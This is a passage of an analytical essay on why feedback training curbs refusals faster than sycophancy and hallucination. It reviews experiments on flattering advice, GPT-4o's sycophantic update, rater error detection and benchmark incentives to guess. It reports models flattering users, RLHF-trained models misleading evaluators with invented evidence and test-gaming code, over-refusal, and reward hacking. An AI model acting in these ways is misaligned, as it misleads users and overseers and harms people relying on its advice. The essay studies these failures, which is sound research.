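| Willingness to repair things | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |

In the second experiment, the effects on the seven-point scale were about one point for being in the right and half a point for repair. They were smaller than with imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own. The *Science* version adds another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, the added experiment varied whether participants believed the answer came from a person or an AI, and those who believed it came from an AI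 were still influenced. The Decoder also reports that 75% of participants who got critical answers apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other party, compared with 50% of those who got supportive ones.

Users' preference for the supportive model was modest, about half a point out of seven in the live chats. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the reported confidence interval suggests that a random user of the supportive model would have about a 59% chance of rating it higher than a random user of the critical model rated theirs. The paid raters in HH-RLHF chose sycophantic answers over the alternative at a similar rate, 58%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but these results don't suggest that users like agreement much more than raters do. The GPT-4o update may have gone wrong mainly because less of the total reward penalized flattery, which allowed training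 to amplify a modest preference.

It is hard to say how much of each effect was due to flattery, because the experiment compared two slanted models and had no neutral one. The critical model was instructed to find the user in the wrong, so some of the difference in willingness to apologize may come from that model persuading people to apologize.

The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was right. The researchers chose situations in which reasonable people could side with either party, so some participants may have been correct to feel justified. The harm is clearer with the imagined conflicts, where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. All the ratings came right after the conversation, so they measure what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

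### Why neutral wording didn't help

The researchers also varied the tone in the first experiment. Some participants read an answer written like a message from a close friend, while others read the same verdict and reasons in a more machine-like style. Tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. The effect apparently came from the verdict and the selection of facts, which were the same in both versions.

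Models' ordinary answers can be just as one-sided without sounding friendly. In an example from Stanford University, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". The answer contains no gushing praise that would alert the user, or a rater, that the model has taken his side.

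Omissions are even harder to notice. In the live chats, the supportive model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical model did so much more often. Yet 7% of participants with the supportive model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the critical model. Stanford takes this to mean that people couldn't tell when a model was being too agreeable. That goes a little far, since more than 90% of participants didn't mention objectivity, but the similar rates do suggest that people didn't find the supportive model especially biased.

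Tone affected how much people liked the answers. When the model used a machine-like style, people rated their willingness to use it again 0.83 points higher after a supportive answer than after a critical one. The gap shrank to 0.26 points with a friendly style, and the supportive answer lost its advantage in moral trust. These interactions were only just statistically significant, so they need to be replicated. If they hold up, a developer could reduce the reward for sycophancy by teaching the model to deliver criticism more warmly, though a warmer tone doesn't make sycophantic advice less harmful.

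### Approval now and approval later

A click made just after reading an answer can reflect only what the user knows at that point. For a programming question that may be enough, because the user can run the code to see whether it works. The man who announced the pregnancy knows that the supportive answer makes him feel better and matches his account of what happened. He doesn't yet know whether his sister-in-law will stop speaking to him, and he will never find out how she would have reacted to an apology he didn't make. His approval is sincere, but the answer's main harms come later, and some of them affect her.

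People also ask for advice partly to learn what they have overlooked. An answer that leaves out the other side can seem complete to someone who overlooked it too.

Defenders of user feedback can argue that approval measured over a longer period might penalize flattery. ChatGPT's own users objected to the April update, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, much as we lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that users had initially rated even problematic ones positively, which suggests that some of them later changed their minds.

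The complaints about GPT-4o are only limited evidence for this. They came from the most vocal users, who may not resemble those in the A/B test, and they began right away rather than after long experience. The A/B test had already measured more than first impressions by tracking whether people came back daily. According to the employees, HH did better on that too, although people can return to something often without being better off.

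Some users also complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. They said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

An average rating can also hide serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, but only seven in a test group of 10,000. Even if constant validation harmed most of those seven, the group's average rating would barely change.

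The value of longer-term approval depends on what a developer measures. Counting return visits could reward the validation that people enjoy at first. Asking users weeks later whether advice about a quarrel had helped would come closer to their interests, especially if they had since heard from the other person. OpenAI has since said that it changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't explain how in its statement. Delayed ratings would work best against flattery that users eventually recognize. Someone whose adviser never mentioned the other side of the quarrel may still be grateful for the advice months later.

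## Why factual errors escape raters

One-sided advice about a quarrel may contain nothing a rater could look up. A rater can look up a factual error, but only by knowing where to look and taking the trouble. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and years. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from 2001. The false titles sound as plausible as the true one, so a rater can't tell them apart by reading.

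A rater can recognize a refusal in seconds, but catching ChatGPT's error would mean doubting the title, finding a library record and comparing the two, which might take two minutes. A short biography could easily contain 15 such claims, so checking them all would take half an hour, and the rater has at least one other answer to judge. Some claims also take expertise to check, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease.

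Raters can save time by checking only some of a response's claims. But if one of 15 claims is false, a rater who checks three at random has a one-in-five chance of finding it.

### How many errors raters need to catch

The detection rate, $d$, is the share of errors that raters notice under their actual working conditions. Suppose that raters compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. When they catch the error, they always choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the correct answer only 45% of the time, perhaps because the false one is more specific or better written. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that they choose the correct answer is then

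$$P = d + 0.45\,(1-d).$$

At a detection rate of 20%, this is 56%, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If the starting model answers correctly 30% of the time and β = 2, the two-class rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.27^2 \approx 0.69,$$

so correct answers rise to 41%. At a detection rate of 5%, they fall to 26%.

| Errors caught | Raters choose the correct answer | Correct after training, β = 2 | Correct after training, β = 10 |
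|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 48% | 26% | 15% |
| 9% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 56% | 41% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 75% | over 99.9% |

Training does harm when raters catch fewer than about 9% of errors, because $P$ then drops below one half. If they caught 90%, correct answers would reach 99%, about as high as refusals in the earlier example. So facts aren't inherently harder to teach than refusals if someone can check them.

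The 9% figure depends on how appealing the false answers are. If raters who miss the error choose the correct answer with probability $q$, they must catch at least a fraction $(0.5-q)/(1-q)$ of errors to keep training from making the model less accurate. This threshold is 9% when $q$ is 45%, but 29% when $q$ is 30%. If $q$ were 50%, catching any errors would improve accuracy.

Errors also differ in how hard they are to catch, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose raters always catch half of the model's errors and never catch the other half. The average detection rate is 50%, but training would nearly eliminate the obvious errors while making the hidden ones more common. A developer who used the same raters to evaluate the model afterwards would see only the improvement.

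### What raters notice

The best evidence on what real raters notice comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

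Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of the ten error types. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since refusals are easy to spot and factual errors take work to check. The rarity of refusals may also explain part of it, because annotators easily agree that an ordinary answer isn't a refusal.

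The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request, or over-refusal, lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency, which means misrepresenting information given in the request. The result doesn't show how raters treat refusals of harmful requests. It also doesn't show how severely they punish harm, because fewer than 1% of the texts were harmful.

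The low weight for factual errors probably comes from a mixture of raters' indifference to truth, missed errors and noisy measurement, and the study can't separate them. The people who scored the texts weren't the people who marked the errors, so many scorers may have missed errors that the markers found. The error marks were also unreliable, which tends to make any feature look less important than it is.

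As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed annotators a text that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less accurate than the model's other texts, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked them as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it influence their judgment of the details.

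In a second experiment, Hosking's team tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave the models instructions that the annotators couldn't see, such as to write authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 of the 1,500 resulting texts themselves to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions. The researchers found that they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Tone had reversed the crowdworkers' ranking of the two styles, so training on their judgments would have favored the less accurate one.

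The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own annotations aren't a perfectly neutral standard. But the bias also appeared in overall scores, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text sounded. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a writer who knows the subject has reason to be direct.

The team also offers preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. But the models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that feedback training was the cause.

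### Can training make errors harder to catch?

If training removes clumsy errors but leaves confident ones, training harder could reduce the share of errors that raters catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an effect of this kind.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question, and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a coding problem. For QuALITY, they trained one model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded a third model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

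The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten programming students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. It paid them more for correct judgments. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers on questions the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Change |
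|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report these changes as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. In all three cases, evaluators approved more answers after training, though the models were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the share of evaluators' judgments that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

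The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but made fewer of the mistakes people look for first. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

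These results, often taken as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does, have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code, reran part of the study, and found that the software had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model usually had to guess.

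The reward models never saw the passages. They scored each argument with only the question and the two possible answers as context, so they could judge little besides how convincing it sounded. In terms of the earlier example, their detection rate was close to zero.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

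When the team removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, which had happened in the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its instructions.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators with limited time can't check long articles either, and that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. They also pointed out that they hadn't told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly.

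Reading 5,000 tokens properly takes far longer than three minutes, but an evaluator who can search a passage for three minutes still has more information than a reward model that never receives it. Withholding the passage from the model being trained doesn't simulate anything about evaluators. Chandna's team notes that the original paper doesn't mention either decision to withhold the passage, although it presents its setup as standard practice.

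The critique corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so it can't show whether the corrected model's remaining errors were unusually convincing. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain that model. The programming result is still the more credible of the two because the model's reward depended partly on whether the program worked, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

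The study shows that when the reward carries almost no information about truth, training can produce models whose wrong answers fool people who have the passage in front of them. It doesn't establish that normal feedback training makes models misleading. When Wen's team rewarded correctness instead in the same study, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which supports this reading.

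The figures from before reinforcement learning also remain useful because they don't depend on the flawed rewards. Motivated evaluators who could consult the passage accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to reading questions, and programming students accepted 30% of wrong programs.

### Errors that exist before feedback training

Raters would matter less if models made few errors before feedback training. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors are a predictable result of pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. They find that errors would arise even if every statement in the training text were true.

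Their argument connects producing true statements to recognizing them. They turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. If $m$ is the share that it misclassifies, then

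$$\text{rate of false statements generated} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than $|E|$. For example, only one of 365 possible dates is a person's birthday. The term δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability it gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual frequency in the text.

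The proof follows from the two mistakes the judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. So if the judge accepts a tenth of the false statements, the model must generate false statements at least a tenth of the time. The judge rejects a true statement if the model gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text, and most of the ones it generates will be false because there are many more false statements than true ones. Each mistake affects only half of the test mixture, which is why $m$ is doubled.

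The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only have learned it from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. They adapt Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

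If no pattern separates true from false claims about facts such as birthdays, neither the model nor a rater can judge them by plausibility, so the rater has to look each one up. Common misconceptions are easier to correct because the same few come up repeatedly and raters can learn to recognize them. This may be why feedback training improved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions, more readily than it reduced invented details.

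Errors are still not inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai's team points out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never invents anything. An assistant could similarly learn to abstain when it is unsure, but this depends on whether its training rewards abstaining.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing never scores worse on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

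They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. At 90%, it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, it should answer in both cases.

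OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. These results show how much the scoring rule matters. The last two rows apply the proposed penalties to the published results.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
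| Score, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any serious penalty for errors would reverse the ranking. Under such a penalty, both models would have scored better by abstaining on every question, but nobody had told them about one, so these scores don't show how they would respond to it.

This incentive to guess exists even on benchmarks, which have an answer key, and it becomes stronger when raters miss errors. Suppose raters prefer "I don't know" to an answer only if they catch an error in the answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ loses to an abstention with probability $(1-p)\,d$, where $d$ is the share of errors that raters catch. If raters catch 20% of errors, even a model that is always wrong would win 80% of these comparisons. Abstaining can't win a majority unless raters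 catch more than half of all errors.

Real raters may sometimes give credit for an honest admission. But Hosking's raters penalized refusals of reasonable requests more than any other failing, and an abstention can look like such a refusal. Telling the models to sound uncertain also raised the refusal rate in that study from 3.5% to 24%.

Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't show how much of models' current guessing is caused by benchmarks. A developer can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released a model that declined to answer half the questions in SimpleQA and scored two points lower on accuracy than an older model.

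### Calibration and abstention

A model needs some measure of its own uncertainty to abstain at the right times. Pretraining tends to provide one, because it penalizes the model for giving too much or too little probability to what comes next. If the model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its probabilities would improve its score. Feedback training lacks this correction because it rewards the answers evaluators prefer, regardless of the probability the model gives them.

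Suppose that a calibrated model gives a 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and that raters' preferences create a reward gap of 1 in favor of the first. With β = 2, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the model now gives the first answer a probability of 92%. On questions like this one, the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

GPT-4's loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions is the best-known case. Kalai's team reprints OpenAI's charts as evidence that training for something other than prediction can break calibration. But the charts cover only one model from 2023 and only the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so they don't show whether later assistants express doubt appropriately in words.

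More recent work suggests that models can still make some use of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. When researchers did state a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about two thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold.

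Ordinary training doesn't reliably teach models to use this ability to abstain appropriately. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and better reasoners weren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions, while a small model trained specifically for this could match or beat much larger ones. Fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain, according to earlier research cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

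In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The size of the reward matters, though. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, earned 1 point for solving a school math problem, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would score the same on average at a penalty of about 2.3 (0.701/0.299). Below that penalty, the model kept answering. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training, which is the counterpart of over-refusal. With a penalty that large,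 answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above about 90%, so a model that used its confidence well would have kept answering the problems it reliably solved.

Math problems have answer keys, so the researchers could penalize every error. Raters can penalize only the errors they catch, and they may reward the rest as if they were correct. A penalty of 9 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 90% confident. If raters catch 20% of errors, though, a wrong answer loses only 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining once the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, wrong answers would earn 0.2 points on average, and the model would score best by never abstaining.

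## Other explanations of the gap, and attempts to close it

Refusals might have improved faster even if raters had caught every error and never favored flattery, because developers may have worked harder on them. Anthropic and OpenAI both had dedicated methods for teaching refusals by 2023, while OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until after April 2025. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the April update, OpenAI told the people who tried the update by hand to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. If effort explains the gap, sycophancy should fall quickly once a developer decides to work on it.

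Another possible limit is knowledge. Any model can produce the words "I can't help with that", but a model that never learned the title of Kalai's dissertation can't state it. Learning to refuse one harmful request also helps a model refuse others, whereas learning one title doesn't help with another. On this view, accuracy should depend mainly on a model's size and training text, and feedback should change it little. This doesn't explain cases like the rice question, where ChatGPT gave the right answer before backing down.

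Models may also learn to agree before feedback training begins. A language model learns to continue text, and people who talk to each other online often hold the same opinions, so a model given a user's opinion may continue with text that agrees. If sycophancy starts this way, it should already appear in base models, which have had no training as assistants, and it might increase as models get better at predicting text.

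These explanations act on different parts of the two-class rule, in which training multiplies the old odds of a behavior by a factor that depends on the reward gap. Inheritance raises the old odds of agreement. Missing knowledge puts the old odds of the true answer close to zero. A lack of effort leaves the reward gap to whatever raters happen to prefer. Suppose a starting model agrees with mistaken users 80% of the time and raters are indifferent. The trained model will also agree 80% of the time, and someone who tests only the finished model might wrongly blame the raters. If the developer then penalizes agreement, creating a reward gap of −1, training at β = 2 cuts agreement to 35%. (These numbers are invented.)

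So a direct training signal can remove an inherited habit. We can infer from its success that the earlier signal, or the effort behind it, was too weak, but not where the habit came from.

### Is sycophancy inherited from pretraining?

The main evidence for inheritance comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one question, a user introduces herself as Alice, a researcher in natural language processing. She says she disagrees with the claim that most recent research on text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Other questions covered philosophy and politics. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the team counted how often a model chose the option that matched the user's view.

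People often cite the resulting graph as proof that RLHF makes models more sycophantic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) first describe the graph as showing that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models, and later as showing that RLHF "does not reduce (and sometimes increases)" sycophancy.

The second description is closer to the graph, which shows sycophancy rising steeply with model size and changing little with the amount of RLHF. Among the largest models, the one with no RLHF was less sycophantic than those with some, but further RLHF made no consistent difference. At 22 billion parameters, sycophancy if anything fell with more RLHF. Perez's team described sycophancy as similar across all amounts of RLHF, including none, and thought this was perhaps to be expected because internet text contains so many conversations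 between like-minded people.

Raters could hardly be the main cause if base models in general behaved this way, but OpenAI's did not. A 2023 blog post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, tested them on the questions about language research and found that they sided with the user barely more often than chance. The rate was 53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for its replacement, davinci-002, and it didn't rise with model size. In the comments, an OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic.

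Readers of the post suggested mundane reasons for the difference. One of Perez's team asked whether the author had averaged probabilities instead of counting how often the agreeing answer was more likely, but counting gave very similar results. Another reader noticed that the post had omitted "I believe the best answer is" from the end of the prompt. Restoring those words raised davinci to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 to 52.6%. A third suspected that Anthropic's supposed base model had already learned from sample conversations with a polite assistant, but Perez denied this.

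Nobody found the cause, so the pretraining text and the exact prompt probably matter a lot. Inheritance from pretraining may well explain some of the sycophancy in Anthropic's early models, but not all models trained on internet text inherit it.

Wei and colleagues tested a third model family, Google's PaLM. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. They suggest that larger models may just be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If so, sycophancy rose with size partly because ability did, since a model has to identify the option a user favors before it can side with them.

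The rater account does not easily explain their next result. Instruction tuning, in which a model trains on examples of tasks phrased as instructions, made every PaLM model more sycophantic, by 26.0% on average for the smallest. Google had built these examples from existing datasets, so no rater had chosen between answers. Wei's team suggests that the models never learned from these examples to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. A model that treats "I disagree with this claim" as a request will comply by disagreeing too.

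In preliminary tests, the team also found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's chatbot Bard, perhaps because of their extra training or standing instructions. This is weak evidence that they aren't sycophantic, because Sharma's team used different tests and found plenty of sycophancy in similar assistants. The contrast suggests that echoing an opinion on a multiple-choice question and abandoning a correct answer under pressure are different behaviors. Echoing an opinion may not even be sycophancy as defined here, because a question with no right answer gives the assistant nothing to correct.

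### Training against sycophancy directly

To test models on facts, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it instead. They could evidently identify the sums as false, so missing knowledge can't explain this failure.

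To fix this, the team trained the models on examples in which the user's opinion was irrelevant. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false statements, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor then agreed or disagreed with each statement, but the correct response depended only on whether the statement was true. The researchers discarded statements that a model misjudged when no opinion was given, because it could learn only to answer those at random. One of the 62-billion-parameter models needed this filter to do well on the sums.

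After 20 minutes to six hours of further training, depending on the model, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums regardless of the user's opinion, though the new training examples contained no arithmetic. The smallest model began agreeing with every false sum. On questions without a right answer, sycophancy fell by only 4.7% to 10.0%. It fell by 8.8% in the smallest model, about a third of what instruction tuning had added.

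Two years later, OpenAI trained a commercial assistant directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's replies for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use, then using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it, and to 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in a random sample of gpt-5-main's replies than in GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less common for paying users, though OpenAI calls these figures preliminary.

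The same card compares these two models on factual accuracy and on jailbreaks, which shows how fast the behaviors changed relative to each other.

| Failure | GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on test messages | 0.145 → 0.052 | 64% lower |
| Replies with at least one major factual error, web search available | – | 44% fewer |
| Share of factual claims containing an error, web search available | – | 26% lower |
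| Short factual questions answered wrongly, no web search | 52% → 47% | 10% lower |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks about nonviolent crime | 6.3% → 6.6% | 5% higher |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks about sexual content | 3.9% → 3.3% | 15% lower |

Less than four months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, sycophancy had improved much more than refusals had, as the effort explanation predicts. This also fits the view that the earlier signal was at fault, because OpenAI added a reward that penalized sycophancy, much as Shapira's team proposed, rather than only collecting more clicks. The two explanations are hard to separate here, since effort helps mostly by providing a better signal.

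GPT-4o was an easy model to improve on because it was still too sycophantic after OpenAI restored the March version. OpenAI also trained on the same kind of score it later reported, and the card doesn't define what that score measures. The A/B results are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but both measures might miss an answer that subtly takes the user's side.

Anthropic's recent results are consistent with this but don't identify a cause. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and hallucination, although it was less aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Sonnet 5 was nevertheless the strongest Claude model tested on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure. Because the strongest model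 on this test was not the most capable one, the result suggests that this kind of honesty depends more on training than on capability.

### The same effort on ten failures

Commercial developers don't divide their effort equally among behaviors, so their results can't show how much effort matters. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closer to holding effort constant. The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open models, one at a time. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about half an hour of training on one processor. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

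The table shows how much of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Giving harmful help in response to a jailbreak | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
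| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Revealing private information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Answering confidently when unsure | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The ten included sycophancy and honesty, and the agents made progress on both. They made the least progress on sycophancy, followed by unwarranted confidence and unsupported claims, even though they tried more methods against sycophancy than against any other failure (221, compared with 152 for jailbreaks). If refusals had improved faster only because developers worked harder on them, roughly equal effort should have produced roughly equal progress.

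The comparison is imperfect because the failures had different tests and often different models. But three rows share a model, Qwen3.5-2B, on which the agents closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% and 79% for two other failures. The other exception to the pattern is the second-best result, which was for a kind of honesty. A model that contradicts its own belief under pressure already has the right answer available and can learn to repeat it.

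The 26% also conceals large differences between kinds of sycophancy. It is a geometric mean of three tests, and Chen and colleagues give the results for two of them. The best method closed 68% of the gap on slanted feedback, where a model praises work because the user likes it. It closed 33% on social sycophancy, measured with posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng's team also used. The third test checks whether a model adopts a wrong answer that the user suggests. Its result must be about

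$$\frac{26.4^3}{67.7 \times 33.3} \approx 8\%.$$

A model with only 2 billion parameters may not have learned many of the answers in that test, so a lack of knowledge could also be limiting this score.

Of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they took from Wei's paper. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain imitation of chosen answers, the agents closed at most 6% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to match the probabilities of a less sycophantic copy of itself. Closing the full 26.4% also required steering that copy's internal activity away from sycophancy.

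A second experiment compared behaviors within a single model. Over a week, twelve agents tried to improve GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, on ten kinds of harm at once, while an AI judge scored conversations from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The best attempt on sexual content lowered the score from 5.86 to 3.25, which is 54% of the way to a perfect score. The best attempt on misinformation lowered it from 7.02 to 6.16, or 14% of the way. Chen's team chose these two harms to show how unevenly the behaviors improved, so a typical pair would differ less.

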